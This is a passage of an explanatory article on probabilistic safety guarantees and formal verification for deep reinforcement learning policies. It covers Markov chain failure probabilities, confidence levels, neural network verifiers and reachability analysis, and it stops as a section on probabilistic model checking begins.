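# Probabilistic safety guarantees for deep reinforcement learning

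## What a probabilistic safety guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs either an action or a probability for each action. Researchers have applied the technique to games, robots, driving, healthcare and the cooling of data centres.

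A probabilistic safety guarantee gives an upper bound on the probability that a given policy, acting in a given model of its environment, reaches an unsafe state. A high average reward does not provide such a bound, because a policy can earn one and still crash occasionally. Training usually maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t]$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One crash in five hundred runs may hardly change that average, and an engineer cannot determine the crash rate by inspecting the network's weights.

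For example, in *COOL-MC*, which demonstrates a verification tool of the same name, Gross (2026) trained a neural network to plan the maintenance of three bridges and computed a 3.5% probability that its policy violates the safety requirement within 20 years. To judge that figure, readers need to know how he derived it from the network and what he assumed about bridges.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

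The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function $Tr(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function, which matters for training but not for the failure probability. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history. An MDP alone does not determine the failure probability, which also depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

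A policy settles those choices. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action. Once a policy fixes the choices, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the transition probabilities of this induced chain as

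$$Tr_\pi(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Tr(s,a,s').$$

They illustrate it with an agent that moves among four positions, A to D. From A, the action UP leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. The stochastic policy picks UP at A with probability 0.3 and DOWN with 0.7. DOWN does not lead to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The formula depends on the policy only through its action probabilities, so a huge network and a small lookup table that return the same probabilities induce the same chain.

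Randomness can also come from the hardware or the policy. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume a deterministic policy and environment, with randomness only from faults in the hardware that carries out the actions. One such fault is the "sticky" action, which executes twice with probability $p$ and once with probability $1-p$. In Bacci and Parker (2022), *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is random and the hardware works without faults. In both papers the states are continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, but each state has only finitely many possible successors, so most of what holds for a finite chain still holds.

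### The k-step failure probability

Mark some of the states as failure states. Write $P_k(s)$ for the probability that a run from state $s$ reaches a failure state within $k$ steps. Bacci and Parker compute it by recursion:

$$P_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure state,} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not a failure state and } k = 0, \\ \sum_{s'} Tr_\pi(s,s')\, P_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

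The failure probability is 1 if the run has already failed, and 0 if it has not failed and no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average of the failure probabilities at the possible next states, with one fewer step remaining.

A toy balancing task has three states: centre, edge and fallen. The policy pushes once per step, and the push sticks with probability 0.2. A sticky push moves the pole from the centre to the edge, or topples it if it is already at the edge. An ordinary push keeps the pole at the centre or returns it there from the edge. With one step left, the failure probability is 0 from the centre and 0.2 from the edge. With two steps left, it is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ from the centre and still 0.2 from the edge. With three steps left, it is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.072$ from the centre and $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.232$ from the edge.

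An engineer can use these probabilities to check whether the failure probability stays below a threshold $p_{safe}$ from every initial state, or to find the initial states from which it does and restrict operation to those. The first use requires the worst case, $\sup\{P_k(s) : s \in S_0\}$, where $S_0$ is the set of initial states. (The 2022 paper prints an infimum here, but the supremum in the 2020 paper fits the definition.) With a threshold of 0.1 and a horizon of three steps, the toy policy is not safe from every initial state, because its worst case is 0.232, but it is safe from the centre. With a fourth step, the failure probability from the centre rises to 0.104, so neither initial state is safe.

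For large or continuous state spaces, nobody can run the recursion from every start, so the methods return an upper bound on $P_k(s)$. A method is sound if its upper bound is never below the true value in the model. A sound method could return 0.15 when the true value is 0.072. The engineer would then reject an acceptable start, but would never accept an unacceptable one.

### The parts of a guarantee

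A complete guarantee specifies the policy, the model, the failure states, the initial states, the horizon and the bound. If the bound is based on data, the guarantee also specifies a confidence level. Two published results are broken down into these parts below.

| Part | Pendulum, Bacci and Parker (2020) | Three bridges, Gross |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Network with three hidden layers of 64 units | Network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm |
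| Model | Known equations of motion; each action executes twice with probability 0.2 | MDP of bridges that deteriorate at random and share a repair budget |
| Failure states | Pole tilted too far to recover | Violations of the bridges' safety requirement |
| Initial states | A range of angles and angular velocities, cut into subregions | One initial state |
| Horizon and bound | 7 steps; a separate upper bound for each subregion, zero in some | 20 years; 3.5% |
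| Confidence level | None needed: computed from the model | None needed: computed from the model |

A guarantee also has to specify how the policy chooses actions. A network that outputs action probabilities can either draw an action at random from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Gross and Spieker checked both methods with the same network weights on a simplified version of the climbing game *Crazy Climber*. The probability of an eventual collision was 0 when the agent always took the most probable action and 1 when it drew from the probabilities.

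Most of the doubt is about the model. Gross constructed the transition probabilities and deterioration rates without data from real bridges, and he warns readers to treat the absolute figures with caution. He also assumes that the inspectors' condition ratings are true, although studies find that inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. The 3.5% is therefore a probability in the model, not an estimate of the risk to an actual bridge. It is still useful for judging the policy, because the lowest probability that any policy can achieve in the same model is 0%, so training left some avoidable risk.

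A safety guarantee depends on how it treats initial states, because the worst-case failure probability over them can be far higher than the average. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if the whole trajectory stays inside the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$, and they draw the initial state from a distribution. If runs start in ten regions with equal frequency, and the policy always fails from one region and never from the other nine, its failure probability is 0.1 on average and 1 in the worst case.

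### How risk accumulates over the horizon

A failure probability without a horizon means very little. Suppose that from every state short of failure the probability of failing at the next step is $p$. The run survives $k$ steps with probability $(1-p)^k$, so it fails within $k$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the failure probability at each step is $p = 0.001$, the probability of failing within $k = 100$ steps is 0.095. For $p = 0.02$ it is 0.87, so a policy that is 98% safe at each step will probably fail within 100 steps. Keeping the failure probability over 100 steps at 0.01 requires $p$ to be about 0.0001.

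Usually $p$ varies between states and the engineer knows only an upper bound on it. The formula then also gives an upper bound, which is sometimes loose. In the toy balancing task, $p$ is at most 0.2, so the formula gives a bound of 0.488 over three steps, while the recursion gave 0.232 starting from the edge and 0.072 starting from the centre.

If the per-step risk never falls below some positive number, the probability of failure approaches 1 as the horizon grows. A useful bound over unlimited time therefore requires the risk to die out. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) meets this requirement with a target set that the system does not leave once it enters. If the system needs at most $K$ steps to reach the target, a one-step guarantee of $1-\epsilon$ becomes $(1-\epsilon)^K$, and the exponent does not grow after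 the system arrives. The guarantee is better for states with a smaller $K$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is 0.905 for $K = 100$ and 0.980 for $K = 20$.

Another way is to divide the allowed risk among the steps. By Boole's inequality (the union bound), the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *RECREG* (2026), which concerns a component that overrides a policy's risky actions, assigns a risk budget $\epsilon_t$ to each step $t$. If the budgets sum to no more than $\epsilon$, and a backup policy already meets the overall limit from every initial state, then the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, budgets of 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on stay within the limit however long the run. If every step has the same risk, the sum grows with the number of steps and is useless as a bound once it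 reaches 1. A hundred steps at 0.001 give 0.1, close to the exact 0.095, but a hundred steps at 0.02 give 2.

### Expected cost and failure probability

Much work in safe reinforcement learning, the field that builds safety requirements into training, assigns a cost to undesirable steps and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay below a threshold, rather than bounding the probability of failure. An MDP with such a requirement is called a constrained MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this formulation among the most popular of the seven they compare. It is popular largely because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same training methods can handle both.

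Policies with the same expected cost can have different failure probabilities. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy with an expected cost of 0.1 per run could take ten unsafe steps in one run out of a hundred, which gives a failure probability of 0.01. It could also take a single unsafe step in one run out of ten, which gives a failure probability of 0.1.

Expected cost gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Every failed run contains at least one unsafe step, so the failure probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues derive this bound from Boole's inequality. If the expected cost is 0.1, the failure probability is at most 0.1, though it may be lower. A threshold of 1 or more does not limit the failure probability at all, because a policy could take one unsafe step in every run and still satisfy the constraint. Chen and colleagues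 object to cost constraints for this reason, and give driving as a case where even one collision is too many.

The cap also holds only if the count is undiscounted, and many formulations discount it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to fail once, at step 500, has an expected discounted cost of about 0.007, so it would meet a threshold of 0.1.

A cost constraint can be made strict enough to imply the probability bound. Chen and colleagues show that for runs of $T+1$ states, it is enough to require an expected fraction of safe states of at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$. For $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 states, that fraction is 0.9999, which allows an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run. The policy above that fails in one run out of a hundred, with ten unsafe steps each time, meets the probability requirement of 0.01 but averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run, ten times what this constraint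 allows. Because the stricter constraint excludes such policies, the best reward that training can reach may be lower.

If a run incurs a cost of 1 at its first failure and no other cost, its total cost is either 0 or 1, and the expected total cost equals the failure probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this to rewrite a limit on the failure probability as an ordinary constrained MDP. Recent papers also state the probability requirement directly. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes reward over policies whose probability of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most a given $\delta$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total cost of a run, rather than its expectation, to stay below a threshold with high probability. If the cost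 is the number of unsafe steps and the threshold is below 1, this also bounds the failure probability.

### Probability, confidence and belief

A failure probability is the expected fraction of runs that fail when the same policy runs many times in the same model. When researchers compute it from a fully specified model, the only remaining uncertainty is about the model.

The confidence level of a guarantee reflects the randomness of the data used to derive it. Suppose that an engineer watches 300 independent runs and sees no failure. If the true failure probability were 0.01, this would happen with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, and if it were higher, less often still. The engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01. This means that if the whole exercise were repeated many times with fresh data, the stated bound would be correct at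 least 95% of the time. In the remaining cases the true failure probability could exceed the bound by any amount, so even a guarantee of "one in a million, at 95% confidence" does not rule out a much higher failure probability.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) states that, with confidence $\delta$, trajectories violate the safety constraints with probability below $\epsilon$. Guarantees with these two numbers are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The meaning of $\delta$ varies between papers. Here it is the confidence level, but Chen and colleagues use it for the tolerated failure probability.

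*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses $\delta$ in yet another way. Its theorem states that an expected-cost constraint holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning and of the sampled models. Vignola and colleagues point out that individual trajectories can still exceed the cost limit, so $2\delta$ is not the probability of an unsafe trajectory, though the phrase "safe with high probability" could suggest that it is. They also note a limit of classical scenario optimisation, which draws scenarios from a distribution and finds a decision that works for all of them. With high confidence, that decision has a small violation probability under the distribution, but this does not certify it for a particular system that was not drawn from the distribution.

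A researcher's degree of belief is a different kind of probability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) distinguishes it from the probability of failure, which concerns repeated executions. Inspection and testing make an assessor more or less confident that the software has no faults, and she can express that confidence as a probability too. Confusing the two greatly changes the result. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and thinks that if it is faulty, it fails on each use with probability 0.02. Her probability that it survives 100 independent uses is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.98^{100} \approx 0.91$. For a program known to fail at that rate, the probability is 0.13, and nearly all of the difference comes from her 90% confidence in fault-freeness.

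*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for arguing that a system is fit for use, separates the two by stating both a probability of failure $x$ and the confidence $c$ with which it is held. The meaning of $c$ is definite when it comes from statistical testing and less so when it comes from judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the practice of giving each claim in a safety argument a confidence value and multiplying the values together. Four independent claims at 0.95 leave 0.81 for the conclusion, and the paper describes the adjustments that assessors then make as ad hoc and subjective. Such a number can reasonably summarise an expert's opinion, but it should not be used in place of a computed failure probability, which itself does not measure how far to trust the model.

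### Where a guarantee can enter

Engineers can obtain a guarantee in three ways. They can train the network and verify it afterwards, as Bacci and Parker do. This places no restriction on training or execution, but if the bound is too high, they learn only that they cannot certify this policy. They can also replace the network with a simpler policy, such as a decision tree trained to imitate it, and verify that policy. The guarantee then covers only the replacement. Finally, they can intervene while the system runs or learns, using a shield that blocks disallowed actions or training that stays within safe limits. The guarantee then covers the policy and the safeguard together, and no longer holds if someone removes the safeguard.

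## Formal verification of a policy network without probabilities

Verifying a policy network after training requires analysing its behaviour on whole regions of states, because a continuous state space has too many states to test one by one. Formal verification tools check whether a property holds throughout a region and return a proof, a counterexample or no answer, but usually no probability. MOSAIC, Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, starts with the same kind of analysis and adds probabilities.

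### A single decision and a whole run

Let $f$ be the network, $X$ a region of inputs and $Y$ a set of forbidden outputs. The one-step question is whether

$$\exists x \in X : f(x) \in Y.$$

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates formal verification with a robot whose network scores three actions: forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is straight ahead, $X$ contains every sensor reading within a noise margin of the true one, and $Y$ contains every output that ranks forward highest. Whether any reading in $X$ produces an output in $Y$ depends only on the network, so the verifier needs no model of the environment.

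Closed-loop verification checks whether any run from a set of initial states reaches a failure state, either within $k$ steps or ever. The verifier also needs a model of how each action changes the state.

A policy can pass a one-step check on every input and still fail in the closed loop. Suppose a car can either cruise or brake at 5 m/s², and its designers forbid cruising within 10 m of a wall. The policy cruises beyond 10 m and brakes within 10 m, so it obeys the rule on every input. But a car travelling at 20 m/s needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 17 m/s. Conversely, a policy that breaks a one-step rule on some inputs may never crash, if no run reaches those inputs.

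### Searching for a counterexample

Most verifiers are designed for ReLU networks. A ReLU is the function $\max(0,z)$, which a neuron applies to a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values. It is active if $z$ is positive and inactive otherwise. If we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 300 ReLUs have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive units. The one-step question is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

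A network with two ReLUs can show how the methods differ. Let $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$. This is the absolute value of $x$, so the true output range is $[0,1]$. Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues treated the one-step question as a constraint-solving problem. Their tool is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints describe the input region, the network and the forbidden outputs. Any solution is a counterexample to safety, so a proof that none exists shows that the network is safe over that region.

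Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows the input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent and corrects them as it runs. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when it has to, and in practice it often doesn't.

In $g$, let $p$ be the first ReLU's output and $q$ the second's. Simplex might begin with $x=0$, $p=1$ and $q=0.5$. These values give a forbidden sum of 1.5, but $p$ should be 0 when $x$ is 0. Changing $x$ to 1 repairs $p$, but then $q$ has to be 0 and the sum falls to 1. If further repairs fail, the solver splits the problem into two cases. When $x \geq 0$, the sum is $x$; when $x \leq 0$, it is $-x$. Neither exceeds 1, so the network is safe.

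The main test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks are small, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each, but they were an order of magnitude larger than earlier tools could handle. Marzari and colleagues list Reluplex's successor, Marabou, as sound, meaning that it never certifies a network that has a violation, and complete, meaning that it settles every question given enough time.

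Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles the cases with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, encode a ReLU with input $a$ and output $z$ as

$$0 \leq z - a \leq Mb, \qquad 0 \leq z \leq M(1-b), \qquad b \in \{0,1\},$$

where $M$ is a number larger than any value the neuron can take. Setting $b=0$ forces $z=a$, the active case, and $b=1$ forces $z=0$, the inactive case. An optimiser can then maximise any linear function of the outputs. For $g$ it returns a maximum of 1, which also tells the engineer that the margin to the forbidden set is 0.5.

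Each ReLU adds one such variable, and these variables account for most of the computation. In experiments with closed-loop systems, *OVERT* (2021) found its solver much more sensitive to the variables from the network than to those from the model of the environment. A decision tree is easier to verify because it has no ReLUs.

### Bounding every output at once

Instead of searching for one bad input, a verifier can compute a set that is certain to contain every output the network produces on $X$. If this over-approximation misses the forbidden set, the network is safe on $X$. If it lies entirely inside the forbidden set, every input in $X$ is a violation. If it overlaps the forbidden set only partly, the verifier cannot tell. (Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as the over-approximation lying inside the forbidden set. That is sufficient but not necessary, since a single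 bad input is enough.)

The simplest version passes intervals through the network. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, each ReLU in $g$ has an output in $[0,1]$, so the sum lies in $[0,2]$. This interval overlaps the forbidden set, although the network is safe. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, but they cannot both be 1 for the same $x$.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. On $[0,1]$, the first ReLU lies in $[0,1]$ and the second is 0, so the sum lies in $[0,1]$. On $[-1,0]$, the roles are reversed and the result is the same. The union is $[0,1]$, the true range, which completes the proof. Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, and halving each of a hundred gives about $10^{30}$.

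Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. On $[-1,1]$, the line $(x+1)/2$ lies on or above $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and $(1-x)/2$ lies on or above $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The two lines add up to 1, which proves $g(x) \leq 1$ without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds of this kind through the network on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem and uses the new constraints to tighten them in each part.

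α,β-CROWN won the two latest editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. In the 2026 edition, on which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so one error cancels fifteen successes. Not every entrant offers a proof, though. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe SobolBox, which samples inputs and can report that a network is safe with high confidence but without soundness.

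The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a small numerical tolerance on the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample must satisfy the original constraints exactly before it can overturn another tool's proof. Many verifiers analyse networks in exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks use rounded numbers, so the two can still give different answers very close to a boundary.

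Competition benchmarks include image classifiers and malware detectors as well as policies. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on policies alone, using fully connected ReLU networks trained for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), an aircraft formation task, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. In each case they checked whether sensor noise could change the decision for the worse. Many tools took similar time on ACAS Xu. Run times differed more on the other policies, where bound propagation increasingly outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well on both ACAS Xu and the other policies. All of these checks cover a single step, so they would not have caught the car that brakes too late.

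### Following the system through time

Reachability analysis extends the bounding approach to whole runs. Starting from the set of initial states $X_0$, the verifier computes a set $X_1$ that contains every state reachable in one step, then $X_2$ from $X_1$, and so on. If none of the sets up to $X_k$ contains a failure state, every run is safe for $k$ steps.

Each computed set is slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the error can grow. For example, if the next state is $x+u$ and the policy chooses $u=-x/2$, the true state halves at every step. An interval analysis that bounds the policy separately starts from $[-1,1]$, finds $u$ in $[-0.5,0.5]$, and adds the two intervals to get $[-1.5,1.5]$. The computed set grows by half at every step because the analysis ignores that $u$ always moves the state toward zero. After ten steps the set extends to about 58, while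 the true states lie within 0.001 of zero. Better tools keep the relation between state and action, for example by expressing the bounds on the action as functions of the state.

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition whose neural network category covers closed-loop systems, is the best public record of what these tools can do. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set of solved and unsolved instances was essentially unchanged from 2025. The benchmark networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

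In the spacecraft docking benchmark, a network trained by reinforcement learning must keep the spacecraft under a speed limit for 40 seconds, where the limit depends on the distance to the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computes "explodes over time", so CORA cannot verify the speed limit. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeds only after halving the range of initial velocities. Verifying a controller that balances a pole on a cart is also difficult, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and errors build up over many steps. CORA verified that benchmark after shrinking each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

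The way a policy network is trained can make it much easier to verify. One benchmark has two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained by standard reinforcement learning and the other against sets of perturbed states. CORA verified the standard network in 412 seconds and the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network.

The results also depend on modelling assumptions. In the vertical collision avoidance benchmark, an aircraft descends towards another and a network advises the pilot once per second. The specification requires safety over ten steps for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools that reported results used a fixed rule for choosing it. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and found violations at 25.5 and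 28.5 ft/s. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, only the 19.5 ft/s descent passed. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools modelled the network as updating its action at fixed intervals and verified it. The fourth, immrax, modelled it as acting continuously and found a violation.

Bounded model checking avoids the growing error by encoding the run exactly. Kazak and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019). The method makes one copy of the network for each time step, connects the copies through the model of the environment, and gives the result to a one-step verifier as a single large network. Any solution the verifier finds is a complete run that ends in failure. If there is none, the policy is safe for that many steps, but the proof does not cover later steps. The drawback is that the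 problem grows with each step, so twenty steps of a network with 300 ReLUs make a problem with 6,000.

A related technique, k-induction, can sometimes extend the proof to unlimited time. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) implements it with two checks. The first is that the property holds for the first $k$ steps from every initial state. The second is that whenever the property has held for $k$ steps in a row, starting from any state, it also holds at the next step. For the system that halves its state, the property $|x| \leq 1$ passes with $k=1$, since $|x| \leq 1$ implies $|x/2| \leq 1$. The second check can fail even for a safe policy, because it includes states that no run reaches.

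### Proofs for unlimited time

Bacci and colleagues obtain unbounded guarantees from reachability analysis itself. They compute the sets $X_0, X_1, X_2, \ldots$ and stop when

$$X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1}$$

and none of the sets contains a failure state. At that point the analysis has stopped finding new states, so their union is an invariant, a set that no run ever leaves.

Reaching such a point requires sets of a suitable shape, so the researchers use template polyhedra. The user chooses a finite list of directions $\delta$, and for each one the method computes how far the set $X$ extends in that direction, $\rho(\delta) = \sup\{\langle \delta, x \rangle : x \in X\}$. The polyhedron consists of all points $x$ with $\langle \delta, x \rangle \leq \rho(\delta)$ for every $\delta$ in the list. Horizontal and vertical directions alone give a rectangle, and adding the diagonals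 gives an octagon.

Adaptive cruise control shows why the choice of template matters. Suppose the front car is always exactly 20 m ahead, and the rear car's position is anywhere from 0 to 30 m. A rectangle bounds the rear car to $[0,30]$ and the front car to $[20,50]$, which allows the rear car to be at 30 while the front car is at 20, so the analysis falsely reports that a crash is possible. An octagon rules this out by also bounding the distance between the cars, but it still bounds their positions, which increase forever, so the sets never stop changing. Bacci and colleagues designed a template that keeps the distance and the speeds but drops the absolute positions, and the analysis found an invariant with it.

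For each direction and each action, a MILP finds the furthest next state among those in which the network chooses that action. This keeps the state and action linked. For comparison, the researchers analysed the network in isolation to find the observations for which it picks each action, then ran the system with those ranges, but this approach failed on every policy.

They trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 neurons (32 for the bouncing ball) and allowed 300 seconds for each proof.

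| System | Shape of the sets | Policies proved safe | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | Custom template | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | Custom template | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | Custom template | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
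| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | Custom template | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

A successful verification means that, within the model, the failure probability is zero over any horizon, however the disturbances are distributed within their assumed ranges. A failed verification is harder to interpret, because the method gives an inconclusive answer when an over-approximation touches a failure state. Bacci and colleagues write that only a small fraction of the cruise control policies stay safe once observations are inexact, but the other 17 policies are not necessarily unsafe. The sets may have been too coarse, or time may have run out. The cart-and-pole proofs also assume an endless track, because the researchers removed the limit on the cart's position.

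Another way to get an unbounded proof is to start from an existing one. Control theorists have proved that certain rules keep a system safe forever, whatever controller follows them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reuses such proofs, so it only has to check that the network obeys the rule. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this approach to highway driving. It proves that if the network's output satisfies the derived conditions for every input in the invariant, the safety proof also holds for the network.

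This turns the closed-loop question back into a one-step question, provided that the rule is the right one. The car that hit the wall obeyed a rule that ignored speed. Suppose instead that it decides every 0.1 seconds and may cruise at speed $v$ and distance $d$ only if

$$d - 0.1v \geq \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

The left side is the distance that remains after one more interval of cruising, and the right side is the distance needed to stop. If the car starts with enough room to stop and follows this rule, it will always have enough room. At 20 m/s, it has to brake once the wall is less than 42 m away. If a verifier finds no input on which the network breaks this rule, it has proved that the car never hits the wall.

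### The volume of unsafe inputs

When a policy fails a one-step check, an engineer may want to know how much of the input space is affected. A single counterexample does not tell her. The set of all unsafe inputs is

$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}.$$

Computing the exact size of the unsafe region is #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems that count all solutions rather than find one. Approximate methods are much faster. These include PREMAP, which uses linear bounds to cover the unsafe region, and ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, which use sampling and give only probabilistic guarantees. Marzari and colleagues compare them on vertical collision avoidance (VCAS) and three other tasks. Each cell in the table below gives the share of the unsafe region covered, the approximation error and the running time.

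| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | not reported | 75.5%, 0%, 32.37 s | 76.47%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | not reported | 75.1%, 0%, 85.42 s | 76.51%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | not reported | 78.7%, 0%, 656.47 s | 85.02%, 0.3%, 260.23 s | 90.08%, 0.3%, 66 s |

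On VCAS, RF-ProVe is about 20,000 times faster than the exact method and covers nine tenths of the unsafe region. This result is useful for debugging because it shows the engineer where the policy needs more training, but it is weaker as evidence of safety. On CartPole and LunarLander, all three approximate methods miss about a quarter of the unsafe region, so an engineer who corrected the policy only in the regions they found would leave that quarter uncorrected.

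Some methods give a probability that a single decision is unsafe. PT-LiRPA bounds this probability within a region of uncertain inputs around a given state and, according to Marzari and colleagues, does not need a specific model of the noise. The failure probability of a policy also depends on which states its runs visit.

The fraction of inputs that are unsafe can differ greatly from the failure probability. In the earlier system that halves its state at every step, suppose that runs start anywhere in $[-1,1]$ and that the policy works correctly except when $|x| < 0.001$, where it chooses an action that causes immediate failure. The unsafe inputs make up 0.1% of the volume, but after ten steps every run is within $1/1024$ of zero, so the failure probability over eleven steps is 1. If the policy instead errs whenever $|x| > 0.5$, which is half of the volume, and runs start in $[-0.5,0.5]$,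 no run ever enters the unsafe region and the failure probability is 0.

If a run can fail only after at least one unsafe decision, the union bound gives

$$P_{\text{fail}} \leq \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \Pr(s_t \in \Gamma),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $k$ is the horizon. The volume of $\Gamma$ does not appear in this formula. To use it, an engineer would have to know how strongly the runs concentrate in $\Gamma$. If the initial states in the first example are uniformly distributed, the runs at step ten are 1,024 times as dense near zero as they were at the start, which is enough to turn 0.1% of the volume into certain failure. A good controller typically steers its system towards a small set of states, so this kind of concentration is normal.

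## Model checking a policy when the states can be listed

If a computer can list all of a model's states, an engineer can run the network on each state instead of bounding its outputs over whole regions, and then compute the failure probability itself. This technique is called probabilistic model checking, and *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main tools for applying it to these models.

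The calculation assumes that the computer can list the states, the engineer knows the transition probabilities, and the policy either depends only on the current state or has finite memory.

### From a model file to a Markov chain

The engineer first writes the MDP in a modelling language, usually that of PRISM, which Storm also reads. A model consists of variables and commands such as this one:

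`[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);`

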